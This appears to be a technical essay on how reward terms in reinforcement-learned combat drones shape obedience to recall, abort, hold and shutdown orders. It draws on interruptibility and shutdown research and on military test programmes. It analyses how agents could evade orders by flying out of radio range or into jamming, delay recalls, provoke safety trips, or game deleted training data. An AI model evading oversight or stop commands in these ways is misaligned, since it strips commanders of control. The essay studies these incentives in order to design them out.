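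PHANG-MAN's training included no orders, so none could distort its learning targets. If a developer added recalls, and each imposed step towards home was worth 0.2 points less than the policy's own choice, a 25-step target that started just before the recall would be about 4.2 points too low. PHANG-MAN's software drew the number of steps at random from 1 to 25, which reduces the average shortfall to about 2.2 points. Training would then undervalue situations in which recalls were common and steer the aircraft away from them. If only one in a hundred visits to a situation ended in a recall, the effect would shrink to about 0.02 points.

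The survival term affects the shortfall in reward when a stop order overrides the agent's policy. Under heavy fire, an agent with a large loss penalty would turn away anyway, so the shortfall from an imposed recall is close to zero. An imposed hold within range of the same missiles differs sharply from what the policy would have chosen, and the shortfall grows with the loss penalty. Recalls and holds in the same training programme could therefore teach the aircraft different things.

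Developers leave out the correction because they often get better results without it. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) explains that uncorrected targets make updates less erratic but values less accurate. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton, 2019) found that Sarsa averaged −309 points per episode on a simple driving task without a correction, against −829 with one. The paper also notes that it is unclear which policy's values multi-step Q-learning learns.

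A developer could keep most of the benefit by ending each multi-step target when an override begins. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton shortened their targets this way at time limits, after finding that treating a time limit as a termination could have "catastrophic effects".

### When the order goes to another aircraft

An agent in a group can learn from interruptions to its neighbours. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an imagined example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam can still brake, but it is now dangerous to do so.

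If a commander recalls the lead aircraft only when its wingman does not need cover, the wingman could prevent recalls by staying in positions where it does. It gains from this if recalls lower its reward. A shared loss penalty makes the problem worse, because the same danger then affects both the commander's reluctance to recall the lead and the pair's score.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, the problem disappears if each agent sees what all the others did and learns the value of the combined actions. Agents that learn only about their own actions still have the problem, even in a game with two agents and two choices. For these agents, the solution is to signal whenever any agent has been interrupted and delete those steps from the training data.

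Deleting interrupted steps from the training data is safe only if the decision to interrupt does not depend on how the step turned out. Suppose a commander aborts attacks that start to go wrong, and the developer deletes every aborted attack. The remaining data contain mostly successes, so the agent will overestimate its chances and attack too often. Military commanders do abort attacks because they are going wrong, so deletion is riskier here than in the proof.

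### An order the policy can see

The remaining option is to give the policy an input for each order, issue orders during training and reward compliance. Only this method lets a policy practise a recall, including how to turn without exposing its tail and how much fuel to keep. The reward has to exceed what the agent gives up by complying. This gives the agent a reason to provoke recalls, which the developer can remove by issuing them at random times, regardless of what the aircraft does.

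Another gridworld test by Leike and colleagues shows that agents readily learn to change their behaviour in response to such an input. A robot could see whether a supervisor was present, and it lost 30 points for taking a forbidden shortcut only if one was. Both algorithms learned to take the long way round under supervision and the shortcut otherwise. This is the desired behaviour for a recall signal, since the aircraft should fight until the signal comes and then leave.

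The policy may learn to respond to something that merely accompanied the stop order. If every recall in training came over a strong radio link, or early in the fight, compliance might depend on those conditions too. Randomizing the timing of orders helps, and so does issuing them when obeying would forfeit the most reward, such as when the agent is one hit away from a kill or is told to hold while under fire. If the simulator lets terrain block the radio link, an agent might also learn to fly behind a ridge to avoid receiving orders.

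### Treating an order as information

Some researchers have looked for agents that would accept stop orders without being rewarded for each one. In the off-switch game, devised by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person can switch off a robot that is unsure how much the person values what it is about to do. If people switch the robot off only when its action would be harmful, then an attempt to switch it off is evidence that the action would be harmful, and the robot does better by not disabling the switch. Part of Thorstad's reply to Thornley is based on this idea.

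An agent trained on a fixed combat reward has no such uncertainty, but a developer could introduce some by varying the loss penalty between missions without showing it to the policy. Suppose the penalty is 5 points on missions where the aircraft is expendable and 30 where it is not, and simulated commanders issue recalls only on the latter. With the probabilities used earlier and no alive bonus, continuing is worth 2.49 points when the aircraft is expendable and −9.95 when it is not. Ordinary training would then teach the policy to fight until it received a recall and then leave, because a recall would indicate that the higher penalty applied. The survival term would therefore support obedience.

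The arrangement fails when commanders give orders for other reasons. A commander might recall an expendable aircraft because of a ceasefire, which the reward does not account for. If more than about four in five recalls in training came on expendable missions, continuing would earn more reward on average and the policy would learn to ignore recalls. An agent that treats orders as evidence can also find stronger evidence against stopping, such as a clear view of a nearly beaten enemy.

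### Indifference to the length of an episode

Elliott Thornley approaches the problem through the agent's preferences. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorem showed that this is hard to achieve if the agent prefers being on to being off, or the reverse. One of the theorem's six conditions is that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself. A designer could try to train an aversion to tampering, but Thornley doubts this would be easy. For an aircraft, the designer would have to anticipate every way of escaping an order, from flying behind a ridge to provoking enemy jamming.

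Thornley's alternative is an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It would rather score two kills than one in a five-minute fight, but has no preference between a five-minute fight and a two-minute one. The theorem then has no preference to work on. Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this goal in small grids where the agents collected coins and could press a button to change the length of the game. They measured neutrality as:

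neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

If a game has two possible lengths, the first measure reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent brings about each length half the time. The second measure, usefulness, compares the coins the agent collects with the most available in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that the method reduces performance. If pressing the button extends a game from two steps to five and brings another coin within reach, a conventional agent presses it every time, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. The loss grows with the number of extra coins within reach in the longer game, and it has no upper limit.

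The method has a more basic problem in combat, because being shot down also shortens an episode. An agent with no preference between long and short episodes would have no preference between surviving for five minutes and being destroyed after two, which would cancel the survival term. The developer could continue the episode after the aircraft is lost, so that only stop orders changed its length. Even then, the method would help mainly with deactivation. An order to hold might not change the episode's length, and a recall may lengthen it, since the aircraft still has to fly home. Neutrality also does not make the agent obey orders, and Thornley lists obedience as a separate requirement.

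### Putting orders above everything else

A designer could instead rank obedience above all other reward, so that no survival reward, however large, could outweigh a recall order. Training would compare two policies first by how well they follow orders, and would count kills and losses only to break ties.

An ordinary penalty for disobeying can achieve the same result if it exceeds the most the agent could gain by continuing. In the earlier table of kills, losses and bonuses, that maximum was 10 points, so a penalty of 11 would be enough. The penalty would have to come promptly, because discounting shrinks a delayed one. With strict priority, the designer doesn't have to work out the largest possible gain in advance.

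The rule needs careful wording. If the agent must maximise its chance of following all future orders, it should never go near the enemy, because a downed aircraft cannot obey a recall. If it must minimise the number of orders it disobeys, it can succeed by staying out of radio range. Applying the priority only after an order arrives reduces both problems, but the agent may still have a reason to avoid receiving one.

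A harder objection is that strict priority is safe only if stopping leads to a safe state. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires a stop button or similar procedure that lets a high-risk system halt "in a safe state". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, points out that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state. Even stopping an escalator can injure its riders, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of standing still. Under strict priority, the aircraft would cut its engine over a town if ordered to power down, or fly through a formation of friendly aircraft if ordered home, because no penalty for a crash could outweigh the order.

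The designer can reduce this danger by defining obedience as reaching one of a list of safe states, such as a landing at base or an orbit outside missile range, within a set time. The survival term, ranked below the order, would then lead training to favour the way of reaching a safe state in time that is least likely to lose the aircraft. This works only while a safe state is within reach. For cases where none is, someone must decide beforehand whether the aircraft should obey the order or protect itself and the people below.

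## Recall, abort, hold and deactivation compared

Obeying a stop order can take an aircraft out of danger or into it, and a loss penalty favours whichever choice is safer. Leaving out discounting and every other term in the reward, its effect on obedience is:

points gained by obeying = L × (chance of loss if it disobeys − chance of loss if it obeys)

L is the loss penalty, which the table sets at 10 points. The chances of loss are invented, so the signs of the table's figures matter more than their sizes. The table also includes an order to advance, which is not a stop order, for comparison.

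| Order | Loss if it obeys | Loss if it disobeys | Points gained by obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, safe way home | 2% | 15% | +1.3 |
| Recall, turning away exposes the tail | 30% | 14.5% | −1.55 |
| Abort an attack | 5% | 30% | +2.5 |
| Hold for 30 seconds under fire | 26% | 5% | −2.1 |
| Power down after landing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Self-destruct in flight | 100% | 5% | −9.5 |
| Advance into defended airspace | 40% | 5% | −3.5 |

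An alive bonus generally pushes the same way, except that it also counts against any order that ends the payments.

The hold case assumes a 1 per cent chance of loss every second, so a longer order gives the aircraft more reason to disobey. It can break the hold by leaving, drifting to the far edge of its orbit, or shooting. If a shot removed the threat at once seven times out of ten, the chance of loss would fall from 26 per cent to about 8, and firing would gain 1.8 points before counting any reward for the kill. Soldiers shoot early for the same reason, self-protection, which Arkin hoped machines could do without. A penalty shared across a group can reverse the result, as in the earlier example of a unit that holds so that others can escape.

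An agent that received the full penalty for self-destruction would almost always score better by staying airborne, even when that was dangerous. A designer can exempt ordered losses from the penalty and can also choose a milder form of deactivation. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, suggested that a stop message to a nuclear cruise missile could disarm the warhead, steer the missile towards an ocean and make it climb to where others could see it. A reusable aircraft that disarmed itself and flew to a safe orbit would survive, so a loss penalty would give the agent much less reason to disobey.

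Orders to advance help distinguish disobedience caused by a penalty for losses from disobedience caused by a reward for kills. If an agent hesitates to advance or to hold under fire but leaves promptly when recalled, its behavior is consistent with a loss penalty. An agent that advances readily but is slow to return is more likely to be following its reward for kills.

### A recall that is worth delaying

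In the second row of the table, red is close behind blue when the recall arrives. If blue turns for home at once, it has a 30 per cent chance of being lost. If it fights on for 20 seconds, it runs a 10 per cent risk, but it can then leave from a better position at a risk of 5 per cent:

chance of loss with delay = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%

value of delay = 10 × (0.30 − 0.145) = 1.55 points

Immediate obedience scores higher only if training deducts more than 1.55 points for the 20-second delay, or about 0.08 points per second. Doubling the loss penalty to 20 doubles the required deduction to about 0.16 points per second. A developer who raises the loss penalty late in training without raising the delay penalty could therefore cause an aircraft that had obeyed promptly to start delaying.

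Rewarding kills increases the incentive to delay. If the extra 20 seconds also brought a 20 per cent chance of a kill worth 5 points, delay would gain 2.55 points, and the charge would have to exceed 0.13 per second to outweigh that gain. Without any loss penalty, the threshold would be 0.05 per second.

Delay helps only because the way out gets safer. If leaving were still 30 per cent risky after 20 seconds, fighting on first would raise the total risk to 37 per cent, and the loss penalty would favour leaving at once. Waiting lowers the total risk only if the later exit carries a risk below about 22 per cent. The same agent, with the same reward, could therefore leave promptly in one fight and late in another.

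The drawback of the charge is that it makes the aircraft take the 30 per cent risk. For a $30 million aircraft, the additional 15.5 percentage points of risk add about $4.7 million to the expected loss from each recall of this kind. A commander might gladly accept that loss to honour a ceasefire, but probably not to save fuel. It would make sense to train the agent on two recall orders, one meaning "leave now" and the other "leave when you safely can".

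### How pilots leave a fight

Human pilots learn to delay for the same reason. Air Education and Training Command's *T-38C Employment Fundamentals/Introduction to Fighter Fundamentals (IFF)* (2024), a US Air Force manual for new fighter pilots, lists five objectives for a pilot under attack. The first is to survive, and leaving the fight is only one of three options in the last. A pilot may need to leave because fuel or weapons have run out or more enemies are nearby. According to the manual, none of these reasons justifies giving the opponent an easy missile shot, and a pilot in doubt should not try to leave.

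The manual also describes when to leave a fight. The opponent should be more than 6,000 feet away and shrinking in the pilot's view, with the two aircraft's headings approaching 90 degrees apart. A pilot who is slow and close to the minimum altitude should reconsider leaving. The manual gives these rules for pilots who decide for themselves to leave, and does not apply them to a commander's order. But the geometry is the same, and a pilot who followed the rules with red close behind would not turn for home at once.

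Waiting has limits, though. Navy Flight Manuals' *Flight Procedures*, a US Navy training text, advises pilots that it is usually desirable to stay until they get a kill, but that their chance of being killed rises the longer they stay. In a horizontal scissors, two slow aircraft weave across each other's paths, each trying to get behind the other. Navy Flight Manuals' *Disengagement/Bugout* calls leaving this position possibly one of the hardest moves a fighter pilot makes, and adds that the only thing worse is to stay and let the situation deteriorate. In a scissors, leaving later may well carry more than the 22 per cent risk at which delay stops being worthwhile.

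Naval trainees also learn to leave a fight before they are in trouble. *Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering* (2016), a textbook from CNATRA, the Navy's air training command, lists six objectives for a fight that starts on equal terms. The last is to separate "prior to becoming defensive". A drone recalled at that stage would risk much less by obeying than one recalled after an enemy aircraft has moved in behind it.

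The specification for a drone therefore has to state how much delay the buyer will accept, in what circumstances, and what the aircraft may do in the meantime. Navy Flight Manuals warns that chances to leave rarely just appear, so the pilot has to create them by manoeuvring. The same text allows an attack if it will bring a quick kill, since it is "a whole lot easier to disengage from a dead bandit". For a drone, that advice would be a large loophole, because almost any continued attack could pass for preparation to leave. A buyer could close it by forbidding new shots after a recall, or by allowing them only against an aircraft that is about to fire.

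The remaining cases could be handled the way Navy fighter pairs handle leaving a fight. One pilot fights while the other, who usually has the better view of the situation, sets the time and heading for leaving. The engaged pilot then reports, if necessary, whether he can get away, according to Navy Flight Manuals' *Air Combat Maneuvering*. A drone could answer a recall with "cannot comply yet", which would let the commander insist, wait or send help. If the policy itself chose when to send that reply, and the reply suspended the penalty for delay, the policy would learn to send it whenever staying earned more reward. Calculating the reply from range and angle, much as the Air Force's cues do, would avoid this.

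### Abort as a feature that armies buy

Breaking off an attack usually reduces the danger to the platform, so a loss penalty usually favours an abort. The exception is when the target itself is the threat. For example, an aircraft seconds away from destroying a missile site may be safer if it completes the attack.

Armies already buy loitering munitions with an abort function. These are small one-way weapons that circle until an operator picks a target. A US Army notice for its Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System, reported by ExecutiveGov (2022), required that an operator be able to make the weapon loiter, abort, redirect, arm, disarm and detonate. An earlier request, quoted in Army Technology's *US Army seeks suicide drone loitering munitions*, listed "abort" and "abort and redirect" as separate functions, but neither list includes recall.

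AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade family of loitering munitions, calls its abort feature "wave-off". An operator who sees non-combatants near the target can abort at any time and then attack the same target or another, according to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* gives the limit for aborting as "within seconds of impact". That is a sales description, and an acceptance test would have to measure how many seconds, and how often the command works that late. ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025) still lists wave-off as common to the company's new models, along with encrypted datalinks.

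These accounts describe operator commands and do not mention a learned policy. If a developer did train one for such a weapon, a loss penalty could make the policy less likely to accept an abort, the reverse of the penalty's usual effect. As with the LUCAS drone, the penalty would apply only to weapons lost without a hit, and an aborted weapon may well be lost that way. The U.S. Army's *Army develops critical components for Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System* describes one candidate with a battery life of a little over ten minutes, which leaves limited time for a second attack.

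Suppose a hit earns 10 points, an attack succeeds eight times in ten, and a weapon that obeys a wave-off gets a second attack half the time. Without a loss penalty, attacking is worth 8 points on average and aborting 4. With a 5-point penalty for a wasted weapon, attacking is worth 7 and aborting 1, so the survival term increases the advantage of attacking from 4 points to 6. Waiving the penalty when a weapon runs out of power after a wave-off reduces that advantage to 3.5.

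### When the link fails

A recall has to reach the aircraft, and in war the enemy will try to jam the signal. According to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, an uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link follows a pre-programmed procedure until the link returns or the flight ends safely. These procedures differ between manufacturers and operators. One procedure in Fern's NASA study of those then in use has the aircraft wait a minute and then turn back to base. A flight plan for the military Shadow drone, published by EFF, a US digital-rights group, instead sends the aircraft to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" to wait for contact. If contact does not return, the aircraft is to go to a recovery point and land.

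Lost-link rules amount to stop orders given before take-off, and an opponent can trigger them. If an aircraft is set to return home after a minute without contact, an enemy can recall it by jamming it for a minute. Setting it to continue its mission avoids this, but jamming then keeps its own commander's orders from reaching it.

The rule for lost contact also changes what an agent can gain by losing contact. If the aircraft flies home when contact is lost, an agent with a large penalty for losing the aircraft has a reason to fly into jamming when it is losing a fight. If the aircraft fights on instead, an agent with a large reward for kills has a reason to enter jamming when it is winning. Either agent can do this without disobeying an order it has received.

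The most famous case of an enemy supposedly exploiting such a rule remains in dispute. In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a secret American surveillance drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that his colleagues had jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then sent it false GPS signals. By his account, the drone landed in Iran because its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan, and a height error of a few metres damaged its underside. US officials blamed a malfunction. The law professor Jack Goldsmith also doubted the story in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011). Outside specialists told the Monitor that the method was plausible.

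If the engineer was right, Iran triggered the drone's own return procedure and changed where it returned to without forging an order, so checking the source of every command would not have helped.

False navigation signals have since become a common weapon. Euronews (2024) reported that Ukraine was using them to turn Russian Shahed attack drones back towards Russia or Belarus. Of 110 drones and decoys launched in one night, Ukraine shot down 52, and another 50 went missing without reaching their targets. *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones into NATO Airspace*, from the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, describes the reverse. On 8 June 2026 a French jet shot down a drone that had entered Latvia from Russia, and Latvian authorities blamed Russian electronic warfare for its course. A recalled aircraft therefore needs a way to verify the location it is returning to as well as the sender of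 the recall order.

### Orders from the enemy

An aircraft that obeys every recall will also obey a forged one. The specification may therefore require it to refuse orders that fail an authentication check, and a tester should not count such a refusal as resistance.

Fear of forged orders has led a military to do without a stop function. Test missiles in the United States usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio if a missile flew off course. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, citing the journalist Eric Schlosser, says that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's land-based nuclear missiles, refused to put such explosives on operational missiles in case the Soviet Union found a way to detonate them all in flight.

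Frankel, a physicist, argued that designers could meet this objection. In his scheme, each missile's self-destruct code is a random 32-bit number stored in the missile beforehand, so an enemy who intercepts one code learns nothing about the others. There are about 4.3 billion possible codes, so if the receiver accepts only 100 attempts, an enemy who guesses has about one chance in 43 million. To protect against theft of the codes, Frankel proposed splitting each one between several centres and adding a second, "disable" code. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, they could send the disable code to switch off the self-destruct function, and nobody could switch it back on by radio.

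The disable code suits a nuclear launch better than a fighter sortie. A commander who had used it could not stop the aircraft if a ceasefire began while it was on its way. A forged recall usually means one lost sortie, so a buyer would probably do better to keep the recall function on and accept a small risk of misuse.

If the policy had to judge whether an order is genuine, the survival term would again affect whether it obeys. In the recall that exposes blue's tail, delay gains 1.55 points. If training deducted 2 points for delaying a genuine recall and nothing for delaying a forged one, going at once would have the higher expected score only when the order was at least 78 per cent likely to be genuine. With the loss penalty doubled, delay gains 3.1 points and scores higher even if the order is certainly genuine. Obeying a recall along a safe route gains 1.3 points whoever sent it, so the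 loss penalty would favour obeying the enemy unless training also penalised obeying forgeries. If separate software checked each order before the policy received it, the policy would not have to judge whether the order was genuine.

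## Where the stop function sits in an autonomous aircraft

When a stop order arrives by radio, the aircraft's software first checks who sent it. One part of the software then selects a task, such as fighting or flying home, and another turns the task into headings and bank angles. Safety software may change those commands before the control surfaces move. A survival term in the reward directly shapes only the stages trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows how a stop order moves through a typical design.

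| Stage | Learned or hand-written | How a stop order can fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and authentication | Hand-written | The enemy jams or forges the order |
| Selecting a task | Either | A learned selector keeps picking the fight |
| Flying the task | Fighting may be learned, flying home is often hand-written | The aircraft is already somewhere with no safe way out |
| Run-time assurance | Usually hand-written | It acts too late or finds no safe command |
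| Control selector | Hand-written | It has no working controller to switch to |
| Flight controls | Hand-written | Damage keeps the surfaces from responding |

Run-time assurance is separate software that monitors a learned policy and intervenes when the aircraft nears a set limit. The control selector is the switch that determines whose commands reach the aircraft's control surfaces.

### Going home as a separate branch

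An autonomous aircraft can select its tasks with a behaviour tree, a set of branches that the software checks repeatedly in a fixed order of priority. The first branch whose conditions hold controls the aircraft. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) put a learned policy into such a tree, using ASA, a combat simulator that a Brazilian Air Force institute developed. The policy replaced only the node that conducts an engagement. The branches for avoiding collisions, reacting to threats, returning to base, patrolling and flying in formation did not change.

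The policy flew F-16s in two-against-two fights beyond visual range, where aircraft fire missiles at opponents too far away to see. Its reward has no survival term, and it gives no points for kills either. The main term depends on where the aircraft are pointing:

reward = average over all blue–red pairs of (red's angle away from blue − blue's angle away from red) / 180°

Two blue aircraft that point straight at opponents who are flying away earn +1 per step, and a head-on approach earns 0. If the blue pair turned for home with red behind them, they would earn close to −1, the lowest score this term allows. A single network trained on this reward to fly the whole mission would have learned to avoid going home. In the tree, the reward doesn't affect the flight home, because the return branch doesn't use the policy.

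PHANG-MAN uses a learned selector where ASA uses the tree. A developer could add a return routine to the three ways of fighting the selector picks from, and give it an input for the recall order. Whether the selector picked the return routine when ordered would then depend on everything in its reward, including the penalty for exposure to the opponent's gun. If a hand-written rule above the selector started the return routine whenever a valid recall was in force, that decision would not depend on training.

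The order of the branches also affects survival. If threat reactions rank above returning to base, a recalled aircraft that detects a missile will dodge it before going home. If the ranking is reversed, the aircraft will keep flying home despite the missile. The ranking has some of the same effect as a loss penalty, but a buyer can read the ranking and a programmer can change it without retraining anything. Dantas and colleagues similarly write that replacing a single node "kept the system inspectable".

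However, a separate return branch doesn't remove every incentive to avoid a handover. In training, an episode ended when any aircraft was shot down or when a higher-priority branch took over. If the learning algorithm treated a takeover as a termination, with no reward afterwards, the policy would earn more by avoiding takeovers when it had the better angle and provoking them when it had the worse one. It might provoke one by flying close enough to its wingman to trigger collision avoidance. Getting shot down would also end a run of negative rewards, which is a good reason to add a loss penalty. Dantas and colleagues don't report whether any of this happened.

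The policy could also delay a stop, because it holds each heading and speed for about five seconds so that the aircraft commits to a manoeuvre. If a developer let the tree take over only between these commands, a recalled aircraft could fly on for another five seconds, the entire delay allowed in the earlier example specification. The experiments took place only in simulation, at constant altitude and against opponents that did not adapt, so they don't show how well a tree can take control from a policy in a real jet.

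### Watching the policy and overruling it

A tree selects which controller flies but does not check whether that controller's commands are safe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a design that includes this check. In its hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The network sends pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands to the run-time assurance software, which passes them to the control selector and from there to the airframe.

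The software acts as a filter. If the network's command is safe, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter finds the closest safe command:

minimise ‖network's command − command sent‖², subject to every safety limit

In Have Leash, the limits keep the wingman away from the lead and inside a geofence, a boundary around the test range. The filter has to look ahead, because an aircraft at a safe distance may already be unable to stop in time. Suppose the wingman must stay 500 feet from the lead, is closing at 100 feet per second, and can reduce that speed by 10 feet per second every second. It needs 100² / (2 × 10) = 500 feet to stop closing, so the filter must act at 1,000 feet. If the filter waited until 700 feet, the wingman would still be closing at about 77 feet per second when it reached the limit.

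A filter of this kind makes a poor stop function, because it would keep a disobedient aircraft inside the geofence but the aircraft could go on fighting there until its fuel ran out. Hobbs and colleagues describe two other types of run-time assurance. A switching system flies a planned safety manoeuvre and then gives control back to the network, which would return a recalled aircraft to the fight. A latched system keeps control until a stated condition holds. A recall needs the latched type, and the condition could be a landing.

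Under the Have Leash design, an operator could not recall a distant aircraft by shrinking the geofence to surround only the base. The interface must first check that the aircraft is far enough inside a new boundary to stay within it, and a distant aircraft would start outside.

The analysis covers what happens if any signal between components is wrong, missing, early or late, or lasts too long or too short a time. The filter may respond late because its calculation takes too long or because its clock has drifted from the selector's. If no safe command exists, the filter alerts the safety pilot, a human on board who can take over at any time, and the selector gives the pilot control. The selector also gives the pilot control if it receives no signal.

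An uncrewed aircraft needs something to take the pilot's place. When the wingman loses track of the lead, Hobbs and colleagues suggest contingency plans such as keeping to the current path, loitering or returning to base. Any of these could serve as the selector's default, but each is dangerous in some places. Loitering, for example, is a bad idea within range of enemy missiles, though it is reasonable over a test range. Have Leash assumes daylight, good weather and no enemy, so its analysis doesn't have to consider an opponent who has left no safe option.

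The safety filter may itself keep the aircraft from following an order. One requirement forbids the wingman from moving to a position in the formation if the move would violate safety, even when the lead commands it. An aircraft with the same filter might turn late after a recall because another aircraft was in the way. A tester who saw only the flight path could blame the learned policy. The design records the inputs and outputs of both the policy and the filter, so the tester could find out which one caused the delay.

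### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that carried the missile-evasion agents, has an automatic and a manual override. The automatic one monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the jet approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s, and engineers left it unchanged when they upgraded the jet for machine learning in 2022. Even this proven system needs some time and space to work. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

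*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots had their own independent switch for disengaging the AI and never had to use it in the 2023 dogfights against crewed F-16s. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, two jets on a collision course would have been 1.1 seconds from impact. A pilot who waited for a clear mistake at that range would have had very little time to correct it.

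The record is good evidence that the agents flew safely within the test rules, but very weak evidence about obedience. The pilot's switch cuts the agent off without needing it to do anything, and the pilots did not need the switch. Kohler gives no count of automatic trips. The example limits that Hobbs and colleagues list are physical quantities such as airspeed, roll and angle of attack, so an aircraft that ignored a recall but stayed within such limits would not cause a trip.

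Hobbs and colleagues propose ending the episode when a safety trip occurs while training the network, so the reward would affect whether trips happen. A trip would then act like the early stop in the earlier calculation. With the loss penalty of 10 points and no kills, the policy would gain about 5 points by causing a trip, for instance by turning too hard. They also require that training either penalise commands that approach the limits or use run-time assurance. In this example, a penalty of more than 5 points for a trip would remove the incentive to cause one.

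Lockheed's agent flew its 27 intercepts on the X-62A in April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT. It steered using data from an infrared sensor that tracked a live T-38 training jet. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Real sensors can be wrong, and in the Have Leash design the network and the filter receive the same reports of where the other aircraft are, so an error could mislead both. The safety pilot can check by looking out of the window, but an uncrewed aircraft would need a second, independent sensor.

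Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which put another company's agent on the jet and tested safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. These rules come closer to a stop function than the safety trips do, because an operator could use them to close an area or forbid an action. Neither Kohler nor DefenseScoop reports how often the rules intervened or describes anyone ordering the agent to break off an intercept.

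### From dogfights to several aircraft beyond visual range

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, AIR, takes this work from one specially built test jet to ordinary F-16s. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 fitted with equipment called VENOM, with a human "on the loop" who supervises and can step in but does not direct every action. According to Aerospace America, the pilot took off, gave control to the agent and took it back to land. The Taiwanese article *國防高階研究計劃局詳述AI控F-16測試 美空軍推進自主戰力* (林, 2026) reports that the equipment connects to the flight controls and mission systems without changing the F-16's core software, and that the pilot can switch between manual and AI control. Switching the agent off therefore leaves the pilot with a normal F-16.

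According to DARPA's *AIR*, the program's goal is AI-driven tactical autonomy for groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range, first on crewed F-16s and then on an uncrewed combat aircraft. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory had already flown one-on-one beyond-visual-range engagements on the X-62A against a simulated opponent in December 2022, The Aviationist reports. AIR tests are due to grow from one aircraft to several over 12 to 24 months, according to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*.

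The functions moving into AI software therefore include flying the jet, operating its sensors and coordinating tactics between aircraft. Military Aerospace's *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job* (2025) describes an $11.4 million AIR contract under which the research company STR is also working on predictive modelling and combining sensor data. In the July flight, the pilot still handled take-off and landing. "AI-driven" software can contain hand-written parts, so these descriptions don't show exactly which parts are learned.

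The boundary between learned policies and hand-written software matters most for the decision to leave a fight. Beyond visual range, turning away is a normal way to escape a missile, so a learned tactical policy should learn much of the flying that a safe recall requires. It could probably leave a fight more skilfully than a fixed routine that points the aircraft at its base. But if the same policy decides when to leave, its reward can affect whether it obeys a recall. A design could avoid this by having hand-written software make the decision and then switch to a learned policy trained only to get home, much as the Swiss fighters have a separate policy for escape.

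### How Collaborative Combat Aircraft took their orders

The CCA flights of 2026 show what kind of order a commander gives, but not which part of the software carries it out. In early October, an F-22 pilot controlled a CCA in flight for the first time, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). Crewed fighters had flown alongside CCAs during the summer without controlling them. In the October flight, the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to an Anduril YFQ-44A, and its autonomy software carried them out in a series of manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

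An earlier test with an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, shows more clearly what such a directive can be. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) lists tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, combat air patrols and simulated engagements. A patrol resembles a hold, and a new waypoint could send the drone home. Neither is the same as cancelling an engagement midway, when a learned fighting policy is most likely to matter.

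The first CCAs should also be able to taxi, take off, patrol between preset waypoints, return to base and land on their own. The Aviationist describes an Anduril video in which operators assign these modes from a control room. If returning to base is a mode that the operator selects, the software may well resemble the Brazilian tree, with the return outside the learned part, though a video of a control room can't confirm this. The competing software suppliers may also divide learned and hand-written parts differently.

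*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that CCAs made their first multi-ship formation flight using beyond-visual-range tactics in November, running Shield AI's Hivemind software. Recalling one aircraft from such a group can leave the others exposed, and in that case a shared loss penalty favours disobeying the order. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) describes another test, in which a General Atomics YFQ-42 launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay. Recalling the aircraft does not stop a missile it has already fired, so an abort has to take effect before the launch.

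### What a separate override leaves open

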